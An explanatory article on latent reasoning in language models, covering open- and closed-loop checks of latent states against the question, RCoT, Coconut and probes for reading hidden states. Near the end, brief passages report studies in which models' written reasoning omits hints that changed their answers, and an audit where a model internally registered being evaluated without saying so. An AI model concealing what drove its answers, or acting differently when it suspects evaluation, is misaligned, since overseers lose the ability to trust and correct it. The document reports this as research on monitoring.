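# Open-loop and closed-loop latent reasoning in language models, and how to check a latent state against the question

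## Latent states, open loops and fidelity to the question

Large language models do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model carries out some or all of those steps in vectors, long lists of numbers that it feeds into its later computation without turning them into words. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, defines this as deduction and drawing conclusions through continuous internal representations rather than an explicit chain of thought. Developers like latent reasoning because it takes little computation and because a vector can hold more information than a word. The drawback is that a person can't read a vector directly. If the model loses a fact from the question halfway through, no sentence shows the loss, and the later computation continues from the damaged vector. This raises the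 problem of how to test such a vector against the question it came from.

### Tokens, hidden states and the chain of thought

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers (probably around 100 of them in today's frontier models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*). At every position in the text, each layer takes the vector from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier positions, and outputs a new vector. These vectors are the model's hidden states. The last one at the last position determines the odds for the next token. In the notation of Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, lightly adapted:

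$$h_t = F_\theta(\mathrm{emb}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{emb}(x_t)), \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far, $F_\theta$ is the stack of layers with its trained weights $\theta$, and $h_t$ is the final hidden state. The matrix $W$ turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again.

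Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer computes a key and a value at each position, and later positions use the keys to weight the values they take in. The model stores these keys and values in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) describes this cache as a pair of matrices per layer with one row for each position, so it grows with the text.

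A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to notes on a scratchpad. The model does the first part of a problem, writes down the intermediate result, and uses that note as input for the next part.

### Replacing written steps with vectors

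Zhu and colleagues put the two kinds of step side by side. A written step is

$$y_{t+1} = \mathrm{Decode}(\mathrm{Transform}(x_t, S_t))$$

and a latent step is

$$z_{t+1} = \mathrm{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the stored context (in an ordinary transformer, the key-value cache), Transform is the work of the layers, and Decode is the reduction of the result to a token. Latent reasoning drops Decode. In the most direct version, the model puts its final hidden state where the next token's embedding would have gone. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as $e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$, where $g$ either leaves the vector alone or applies a learned mapping to it. After $K$ such steps the model goes back to producing words. Coconut, a method from 2024, works this way, and its fed-back vectors go by the name of continuous thoughts. Other systems run the same layers several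 times over, or pass a key-value cache from one reasoning stage to the next. "Latent state" covers all of these: any vector or cache entry that a model produces as intermediate reasoning and reuses later without turning it into text.

The most obvious reason to use latent reasoning is to reduce computation. Existing methods typically use only around ten latent tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). Written reasoning can use far more. In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a method in which a model criticises and revises its own draft in words. Three rounds took an average of 64,381 tokens per question from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The two figures come from different tasks, so their ratio means little, but the latent methods clearly use fewer tokens.

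The other motive is to avoid losing information when a whole vector is reduced to one token. Zhu and colleagues put a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers at 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. That figure is the most the state could hold, not a measure of how much information a model stores there. Later positions can also still read some of what the token leaves out from the cache. But in a standard transformer, information moves only upward through the layers, so the lower layers at the next position receive what the higher layers worked out at this one only through the chosen token. Feeding the vector back removes that restriction. Proponents also suggest that one vector might hold several candidate next steps at once. Cui and colleagues found that it can, though the models they studied tended to drop candidates before exploring them properly.

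The idea may have reached commercial models. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", running some layers repeatedly before writing a token. This takes less computing power per prompt and moves part of the reasoning out of natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that, if so, the model still has to write down much of its reasoning.

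### The bridge problem

An arithmetic problem from *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on checking written solutions against their questions, illustrates the danger. A wooden bridge can carry no more than 5,000 pounds. A truck full of identical 15-pound boxes is about to cross it, and the empty truck and its driver together weigh 3,755 pounds. How many boxes can the truck carry?

In an example from Xue and colleagues, the boxes can weigh at most 5,000 − 3,755 = 1,245 pounds in total. Each box weighs 15 pounds, so the correct answer is 1,245 / 15 = 83 boxes. ChatGPT did the subtraction correctly but then used 16 pounds per box, 15 for the contents and one for the box itself. Since 1,245 / 16 is a little under 78, it answered 77.

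The answer 77 looks plausible. It is a whole number of about the right size, and a truck with 77 boxes would cross safely with 90 pounds to spare. The error shows only when someone checks the solution against the question and sees that it uses 16 where the question gives 15. Each of the three weights is a condition, meaning a fact, quantity or restriction in the question that the answer must respect. ChatGPT wrote out its solution, so anyone can find the wrong condition in the text. If a model worked on the same problem in latent vectors, and a 16 replaced the 15 somewhere among thousands of numbers, the model would still write "77", but readers would have no written step in which to find the error.

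### Open and closed loops

Control engineers distinguish two ways of handling such errors. An open-loop controller computes its action without measuring the output it is supposed to control, while a closed-loop controller measures that output and uses the measurement. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses a car's cruise control as an example. In its simplified model, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. To hold 65 mph, the open-loop controller sets the throttle to 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. This keeps the car at exactly 65 mph on a level road, but on a 1% uphill grade the car slows to 60 mph and the controller does not correct for it.

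The closed-loop controller uses the speedometer. It sets the throttle angle $u$ to ten times the gap between the desired speed $r$ and the actual speed $y$:

$$u = 10(r - y)$$

The same hill now costs about 0.05 mph instead of 5. (The car also settles roughly 0.6 mph below the target even on the flat, because this controller needs some gap to open the throttle at all.)

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to another control textbook, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle so that each influences the other. If the connection is broken, the loop is open. A driver who glances at the speedometer but does nothing in response therefore has an open loop. The sensor also has to measure the right quantity. Pearson gives the example of a thermostat near a roaring fire in the living room, which can hold its own corner at exactly 68°F while someone in the study is cold.

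For latent reasoning, the question takes the place of the desired speed. The quantity to measure is the state's fidelity, or how well it preserves the question's conditions. The loop closes when a measured mismatch changes the later computation, for instance by making the model compute the state again. An input-anchored check is any test that uses the original question as its reference. Many plausible tests don't, such as measuring the model's confidence or whether repeated runs agree. A model that has settled on 16-pound boxes can be confident and give 77 every time.

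### Open-loop latent conditioning

Yuan and colleagues, whose method ReLAT trains a model to rebuild the question from its latent state, describe the usual arrangement in two equations:

$$\mathcal{E} = g_\theta(Q), \qquad z = f_\theta([Q;\mathcal{E}])$$

An upstream computation $g_\theta$ turns the question $Q$ into a latent state $\mathcal{E} = (e_1,\dots,e_K)$, a sequence of $K$ vectors. The square brackets denote concatenation, and a downstream computation $f_\theta$ uses both $Q$ and $\mathcal{E}$ to produce $z$, which leads to the answer. Yuan and colleagues call this pattern "open-loop latent conditioning". It includes no comparison of $\mathcal{E}$ with $Q$, so $f_\theta$ processes a bad state the same way as a good one.

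The original question $Q$ gives some protection against a faulty latent state, because $f_\theta$ receives it along with the vectors. In the bridge problem, $f_\theta$ might go by the words "each weighing 15 pounds", and sometimes it presumably does. But nothing in the equations makes it favor the words over the vectors. The answer is 77 if it follows the vectors and 83 if it follows the words. In the second case the fault in the state stays hidden, perhaps until a harder problem where the downstream computation depends more on the state. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection $Q$ gives.

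Yuan and colleagues distinguish $\mathcal{E}$ from the hidden states that every language model has, which nobody tests against the question either. They argue that ordinary hidden states belong to a single forward pass (one run through the layers), while a latent reasoner deliberately reuses $\mathcal{E}$ as an input to later computation, so a missing or distorted condition can influence everything after it. The distinction is a bit less sharp than that, because ordinary text generation also reuses earlier hidden states through the key-value cache. But latent reasoning steps produce no tokens that someone could compare with the question, as they could with a written chain of thought.

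Training could in principle make the latent states reliable enough that nobody needs to test them, but most systems train only on the final answer and typically leave the states unconstrained, according to *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026). Cui and colleagues describe two systems that do more. During training, SIM-CoT decodes each latent state back into the written step it replaces, and CoLaR trains its latent states to match averages of the representations of written tokens. Both methods push the states towards the right content on the training problems, but the finished model still uses its states untested when it answers a new question, so the loop remains open.

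### Readable, faithful, used, correct

Claims that latent states are "meaningful" or "opaque" tend to conflate four properties, and a state can have any one of them while lacking others.

A state is readable if some method recovers its content in a form that people understand, so readability depends on the method as much as on the state. *LaTER* (2026) describes a simple probe that shows the token the model would score highest. On Qwen3-14B and two other reasoning models, early latent states often came out as empty strings or line breaks, and later ones often as the markers that end a passage. A blank reading could mean that the state contains little or that the probe can't recover what it contains. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) applies more elaborate methods to models of up to 8 billion parameters, and reports structural and causal evidence that latent vectors carry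 meaning and that researchers can steer a model by changing them. Yuan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that intermediate states are "no longer inspectable", although the tools for inspecting them give only a partial view.

Yuan and colleagues define a state as faithful to the question $Q$ if it preserves the task-specific constraints that $Q$ expresses. This doesn't depend on whether a probe can read the state. In the bridge problem, a state that contains 5,000, 3,755 and 15 is faithful even if no existing probe can decode those numbers, while a state from which a probe cleanly reads "16 pounds" is unfaithful. "Faithful" also has a second meaning in this field. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), for instance, uses "unfaithfulness" for written reasoning that differs from the model's real internal reasoning. Written reasoning can be faithful in that sense and still get the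 weight of the boxes wrong.

Use is the causal effect of the state on the answer, and some latent-reasoning models show little of it. Cui and colleagues trained small models with four latent methods, then varied the number of latent steps at test time, down to none. On grade-school word problems, CODI still got around 30% right with no latent steps. On ProsQA, which consists of logic puzzles, removing the steps made almost no difference to three of the four methods. The fourth, CoLaR, fell to nearly zero on the word problems and close to chance on the puzzles without its latent steps. Whether the answer depends on the latent state therefore varies with the training method and the task. A state could hold all three weights from the bridge problem while the model takes its answer straight from the text, and the state would then pass a check even though it had no influence on the answer.

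A latent state can preserve the question even when the model's reasoning is wrong. A model could keep and use every condition but add where it should subtract, which gives (5,000 + 3,755) / 15, or 583 boxes. A latent state that copied the question word for word would have perfect fidelity and contain no reasoning. Yuan and colleagues accept this, and present the ability to rebuild the question as a structural check that doesn't guarantee correctness.

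A state can also be useful and still fail a check based on rebuilding the question from it, which is a more awkward problem for the check. Suppose the state holds only 1,245 and 15. It has dropped the bridge's limit and the truck's weight, so nobody could rebuild the full question from it, but the last step needs only those two numbers. Good reasoning discards information along the way, so requiring every state to preserve the whole question would penalise a model for making progress, at least where the state represents a late step rather than the whole problem.

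### Written reasoning before anybody checks it

Yuan and colleagues say that moving into latent space removes what made textual reasoning trustworthy, the ability to check at any step whether the reasoning still corresponds to the question. Text allows this check but doesn't ensure that anyone makes it. ChatGPT wrote its assumption about 16-pound boxes in plain English and still went on to 77. Its chain of thought was also an open loop, because the model built on an intermediate result without testing it first. Text does make the loop easy to close, since a person or a second model can compare each line with the question.

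Even then, an overlooked condition is harder to spot than an invented one such as the extra pound, because the reader has to notice that something is missing rather than find a false sentence. The text may also be an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the written steps.

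AI companies already check chains of thought, mostly for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, while granting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that such monitoring can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. But it isn't designed to catch errors like the 16-pound box. Catching those requires comparing the solution with the question condition by condition, which Xue and colleagues designed RCoT to do automatically.

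## Written reasoning checked by rebuilding the question

RCoT, short for Reversing Chain-of-Thought, is based on the idea that someone who sees only a correct and complete solution should be able to work out the question. Xue and colleagues turned this idea into a four-step procedure in which one language model carries out every step, using separate prompts.

1. The model reads the solution, without the question, and writes a problem that the solution would answer.
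2. It splits the original problem and the rebuilt one into lists of conditions.
3. It decides whether each original condition follows from the rebuilt list, and whether each rebuilt condition follows from the original list. It also decides whether the two problems ask for the same thing.
4. If it found a mismatch, it gets a message that names the mismatch and revises the solution. Otherwise the first answer stands.

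If $L_Q$ is the list of original conditions and $L_{\hat Q}$ the rebuilt list, step 3 produces two sets:

$$M=\{a\in L_Q : L_{\hat Q}\not\Rightarrow a\},\qquad A=\{b\in L_{\hat Q} : L_Q\not\Rightarrow b\}$$

$M$ contains the conditions missing from the solution and $A$ contains the ones it added.

In a full example from Xue and colleagues, Lana puts 72 nickels in stacks of 8. ChatGPT divided by 5 instead of 8 (perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents) and answered 14. The rebuilt problem had Lana stacking nickels "in piles of 5", so stacks of 8 went into $M$ and piles of 5 went into $A$. Given both faults, ChatGPT revised its answer to 9. The same method should catch the bridge error. A problem rebuilt from ChatGPT's solution would presumably have 16-pound boxes, which would put the 15-pound condition in $M$ and the 16-pound one in $A$.

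An invented value like this usually appears in both sets, while an overlooked condition appears only in $M$. In another example, Mary gets 18 new potted plants, already has 2 on each of 40 window ledges, and gives away one from each ledge. ChatGPT left out the 18 and answered 40 instead of 58, and the rebuilt problem had no new plants. A misread question can leave both sets empty, which is why RCoT compares the questions separately. For example, a mailman delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to each of 12 houses on each of 81 blocks, and the problem asks how many he delivers per block. ChatGPT used every number correctly but gave the total for all the blocks, 3,888, instead of 48.

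The comparison has to run in both directions. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) explain why for a related problem, checking whether a formal mathematical statement matches its English original. A statement that is too strong still implies everything the original implies, so it will pass a test that checks only whether it implies the original. If a solution to the bridge problem kept all three weights but added a rule that a truck may hold at most 50 boxes, $M$ would be empty and the fault would appear only in $A$.

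### What RCoT gained in 2023

Xue and colleagues tested RCoT with ChatGPT and the open model LLaMA-13B-Chat on seven arithmetic datasets: GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP, AddSub, ASDiv, SingleEq and Date. Because model calls were slow, they averaged results over three random samples of 256 questions from each dataset, or ran the whole dataset three times if it was smaller. When ChatGPT had no worked examples in its prompt, RCoT added 4.1 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and 5.0 on Date, which asks about calendar dates. On the other five datasets it added between 1.1 and 3.1 points. LLaMA gained between 0.7 and 4.7 points.

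These gains are modest, and the extra computation RCoT uses could instead go to generating many solutions and taking a majority vote. With 30 solutions per question, voting averaged 83.5% across the seven datasets, using about 5,600 tokens per question. Three runs of RCoT combined with voting reached 84.5%, one point higher, with a similar number of tokens (about 5,450).

The variations that Xue and colleagues tried are more informative than the headline gains. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent, without worked examples.

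| Procedure | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| "You should double-check your answer", every time | 79.3 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
| RCoT, but the message says only that the answer is wrong | 80.0 | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| RCoT, comparing the two problems whole | 74.2 | 49.6 | 76.1 |
| Full RCoT | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |

Comparing the two problems without splitting them into conditions did worse than no check. Xue and colleagues think a whole problem contains too much information for one comparison, so the model misses details. In their example, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles and wants to put the eggs in groups of 3, but in the rebuilt problem she groups all the items. ChatGPT judged the two problems equivalent when it compared them whole, and found the difference when it compared them condition by condition.

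The whole-problem comparison seems to have raised false alarms as well as missing differences. When RCoT misses an error, the first answer stands, so missed differences alone can't lower accuracy. For accuracy to fall below the unchecked 79.0%, RCoT must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The instruction to double-check similarly lowered accuracy on AQuA.

Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by type of error. RCoT found 5 of 6 overlooked conditions, 16 of 31 invented ones and 5 of 8 misread questions. The other 55 answers had errors in arithmetic or logic, and RCoT found none of those. Its design makes computational errors hard to detect, because a solution that divides 1,245 by 15 and gets 82 instead of 83 still leads back to the right question. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest pairing RCoT with a method that leaves calculation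 to program code.

ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K when people wrote the feedback by hand. Part of that score came from people knowing which answers were wrong, since ChatGPT reached 86.3% when told only that. Naming the specific error added the other 8.3 points. In 2023, ChatGPT's main difficulty was therefore finding the error, and it could usually fix one in a grade-school problem once someone had pointed it out.

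### Self-checking since then

Both models are long obsolete, and the leading models no longer struggle with grade-school arithmetic, but newer models have still made the same type of error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) took models trained to write long chains of thought and tested them on problems with unusual conditions. The models tended to override those conditions and fall back on familiar solutions. In most configurations, they did worse than their base models.

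*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, found that these methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex tasks, but that reasoning models gain little from them and take much longer. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, got larger gains from a more structured check. It first tests the answer against the conditions in the question, then goes through the reasoning claim by claim, and accepts a solution only if it passes both tests. Software tools do the exact calculations, which addresses the arithmetic errors that RCoT misses.

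In the bridge problem, an answer of 77 would pass a test that checked only the weight limit, but it is wrong because the question asks for the maximum and a 78th box would also fit. BiVerify's first test can include checks such as whether the answer is the maximum.

Across 170 competition problems and seven model settings, BiVerify raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. Testing only the answer gave 54.4%, and testing only the reasoning gave 61.4%. BiVerify corrected 40.3% of the initially wrong answers and made 4.1% of the initially right ones wrong. The strongest setting, DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking enabled, stayed at 88.8%, while four simpler methods based on self-criticism or checklists lowered its score to between 81.8% and 86.5%. False alarms are therefore a greater risk for stronger models, because more of their first answers are right and could be made wrong by a needless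 revision.

Checking a problem part by part seems to catch more errors but also to reject more correct answers. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, compared ways of checking translations from English mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 accepted 28 of 289 incorrect translations when it judged each statement whole. A method that had GPT-5.5 judge each component separately accepted only 10, but it rejected 54% of the correct translations, compared with 18% for the whole-statement judge. Two other datasets showed the same trade-off. Which method is better depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person reviews the rejected cases, extra rejections take up the reviewer's time. In RCoT, each rejection prompts the model to rewrite a solution that may have been right.

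A closed loop also has to correct the errors it finds. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately by giving 19 models complete and correct feedback on texts that had to meet conditions such as an exact word count. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Word counts are easier to check than reasoning, but the result shows that a small model can fail to correct its errors even with perfect feedback.

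### Why text allows the check

RCoT depends on three features of written reasoning. The first is that the question and the solution share a code. Both are in English, and "15 pounds" means the same in each, so a reader can turn one into the other without special training. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a formal code in a similar way. Its method translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then uses a solver to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

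Text can also be split into separate conditions. A model can list the bridge's limit, the truck's weight and the weight of a box, and test each one on its own. But nobody knows in advance which part of a latent vector, if any, holds the weight of a box.

The last feature is a reader independent of the writer. At a minimum, the model that rebuilds the question must not have access to the original, because it could copy "15 pounds" from there and the check would pass whatever the solution had used. RCoT meets this requirement, but ChatGPT still reads its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. This weakness can be reduced. Adding the word "Wait" after the error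 removed most of the gap, and Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that open models often fix errors planted in their own reasoning. But changing the model's role does little for errors it made naturally, since Tsui's models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those when they were presented as someone else's. A different model is a safer reader. Mei and Douglas use Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate the Lean statement back into English and GPT-5.5 to compare the result with the source.

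A latent state comes with none of these features ready-made, so Yuan and colleagues, who rebuild the question from vectors, have to supply substitutes.

### When the text omits what decided the answer

Even a perfect comparison of the written reasoning with the question tests only the text, and the model may have reached its answer some other way. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%.

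These percentages depend on the measurement method, and a second classifier put the overall figure at 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a mention in a final verification step doesn't prove the hint had any influence. But by either of Young's figures, the reasoning for at least one changed answer in six left out what had changed it. RCoT could pass such a solution. If the text used 5,000, 3,755 and 15 correctly and then made an error in the division to reach a number someone had suggested, the rebuilt question would match the original.

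The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to two logically opposed questions, with a plausible argument each time. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could read the answer long before the text revealed it, so the models wrote much of their reasoning after settling on an answer. On hard multi-step science questions, they found more signs of genuine reasoning, which suggests that the written steps matter most when the model needs them to reach an answer.

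In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps by cutting a chain of thought off after each one and having the model finish it 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if it shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of responses from the small model Qwen3-1.7B had at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a cue that suggested an answer, only 15% did. Other language models, reading the text alone, were poor at identifying the consequential steps in mathematical reasoning, and even training them for the task helped little when the final answer was correct. To find out whether a step affects the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning and see what happens.

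## Coconut: what can be read from a continuous thought, and whether the answer uses it

Many of the experiments on latent states use Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). These experiments show how much of a latent state researchers can read and how far the answer depends on it.

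### How Coconut works

A Coconut model has two modes. In language mode it produces tokens as usual. A special marker after the question switches it to latent mode, in which it feeds its final hidden state back as the next input. If the marker is token $x_i$, the inputs up to a later latent position $t$ are

$$[\mathrm{emb}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{emb}(x_i),\,h_i,\,h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}]$$

Each $h$ in this list is a continuous thought. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model then writes its answer. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to decide when to stop, but they used a fixed number of thoughts because it worked about as well.

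Coconut trains the model in stages, starting with questions that have ordinary written solutions. Stage $k$ replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step (two for the word problems in GSM8K, one for the logic puzzles in ProsQA).

The bridge problem has two written steps, 5,000 − 3,755 = 1,245 and 1,245 / 15 = 83. In stage 1, two continuous thoughts would replace the subtraction, and the model would have to write the division straight after them. By stage 2 both steps are gone, and the model has to write only the answer. At each stage the training minimises

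$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p(x_t \mid Q,\, e_1,\dots,e_{kc},\, x_{<t})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $e_1,\dots,e_{kc}$ are the continuous thoughts, $x_{<t}$ is the text written since then, and $R$ is the set of positions that still hold written text. The thoughts have no target of their own. Training adjusts them only through their effect on the later text, so in stage 1 a thought improves if it makes "1,245 / 15" more likely. Hao and colleagues point out that this doesn't encourage a thought to compress the step it replaced. It doesn't encourage a thought to preserve the question's conditions either, except where the later text depends on them.

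The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Hao and colleagues measured with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Pause tokens are extra inputs that are the same for every question.

| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
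| Thoughts without the curriculum | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, Coconut was about twice as accurate as a model that answered directly, though written reasoning did better still. Replacing the thoughts with pause tokens lowered accuracy by ten points, so feeding the vectors back helped. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but pause tokens did nearly as well, and so did deleting the written steps without replacing them. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore came from the training schedule rather than the thoughts.

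### Why a continuous thought is hard to read

When a model writes, it in effect rounds each hidden state to a word, which *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* describes as a nearest-neighbour projection. If the model uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score tokens, the top token is roughly the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the hidden state. The next step starts from that embedding. Coconut skips the rounding, so a continuous thought can lie between embeddings and need not correspond to any word.

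A continuous thought may also hold several candidates at once. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a ProsQA puzzle about Alex, who belongs to four made-up categories (lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus). Each leads to further categories, and the model has to work out which of two more distant ones Alex also belongs to. To see which options were open, they switched the model back to words after one thought and recorded the probability of each category. Lempus had the highest, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the highest was 0.87 for rorpus, which follows from grimpus. They conclude that the model had kept grimpus open while lempus was the most probable, much as a breadth-first search explores several branches before choosing one.

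Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, tested whether the rest of the vector matters once the top token is known. Partway through the latent steps of a variant called symbolic Coconut, run on ProsQA puzzles, they converted the current state to its top token, added that token to the context and let the latent reasoning continue. This markedly delayed progress towards the right answer, whereas disturbing the vector by a similar amount without converting it left most of the progress intact. The top token apparently omitted something that the later steps needed, so a reader who sees only that token also misses it.

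The loss function depends only on how likely a vector makes the later text, so two models trained on the same problems could store the weight of a box in entirely different ways. A method for reading one model's thoughts may therefore not work on another's.

### Reading thoughts through the output layer

The simplest way to read a continuous thought is to pass the vector through the output layer, a step that Coconut skips, and list the highest-scoring tokens. Hao and colleagues found that the first thought on a word problem often decodes to an intermediate quantity in the calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, turned this observation into a systematic search.

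The models tested were GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. CODI trains a model with continuous thoughts to give the right answer and also to match, at certain points, the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search starts with 70 at the answer position and looks for 30 and 40 among the ten top-scoring tokens at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 somewhere before the 30, and for 5 and 8 somewhere before the 40. The solution counts as found only if every number appears in the right order.

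Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a strict version of the search, in which every number had to appear in the decoded thoughts, and a lenient version, which could take numbers from the question. The table shows how often the search found a complete solution, in percent.

| Problems and search | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, strict search | 65 | 8 |
| Correct answers, lenient search | 93 | 71 |
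| Wrong answers, lenient search | 36 | 24 |
| Correct answers, best of five unrelated solutions, lenient search | 7 | 2 |

The search rarely found unrelated solutions, so ten tokens per thought aren't enough to find just any calculation. The claim that nobody can inspect latent states is therefore wrong for small models on short problems. The method works less well on longer problems. When Coconut answered correctly, the lenient search found 99% of its two-step solutions but 38% of its five-step ones, though there were only 13 five-step solutions. Some failures come from the method itself, which can miss numbers that span several tokens and valid solutions that aren't on the reference list.

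The gap between correct and wrong answers is harder to interpret. The search begins from the correct answer, which was among the top ten tokens at the answer position only about half the time when the model was wrong. Some of the gap probably comes from this starting condition and is weak evidence about the thoughts.

This search compares the thoughts with a known solution, which nobody has for a new question. The lenient version also takes numbers from the question without checking whether the thoughts contain them, the comparison that would matter most for fidelity. If a model replaced 15 with 16 in the bridge problem, the lenient search would still use the 15 from the question.

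The strict search comes closer to a test of fidelity, and CODI does very badly on it. Yet CODI got 42.2% of the GSM8K problems right, about the same as the 41.6% scored by a model that wrote out its steps. CODI may store the question's numbers in a form that the output layer doesn't reveal, or leave them in the question, where later computation can still access them. If either is true, a check that required every condition to appear in the thoughts would reject states that work.

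Training can make latent states easier to read. LOTUS, a latent-reasoning system with looped layers, trains each latent position to predict a token of a written reference solution. Passing the finished states through the output layer recovers the reference steps and sometimes valid alternatives. One could then compare a decoded step with the question, as RCoT does with written steps, but LOTUS's training compares the states only with the reference solution.

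### Linear maps and translation into text

The output layer can miss information that a vector stores in another form, so researchers also train separate tools to read the vector. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* trains a linear map that turns continuous thoughts into the hidden states of a model writing out the same solution. The researchers average a block of neighbouring thoughts, match the block to a written step by a rule of thumb, and train the map so that its output points in the same direction as the hidden state at the end of that step. The map raised cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, by 0.61 over the unmapped vectors. They also passed the averaged thoughts through the output layer, and the top token was right 38% of the time.

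This does not prove, as they believe it does, that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. Many arithmetic steps resemble one another, so a map could score well partly by learning what a typical step looks like. Comparing each mapped thought with steps from other questions would show how much of the similarity is specific to the matching step. For the bridge problem, the map would also have to separate 15 from 16, and an average similarity doesn't show whether it can. Here, too, the thoughts are compared with a written solution.

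Newer tools translate hidden states into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a hidden state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt state match the original. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

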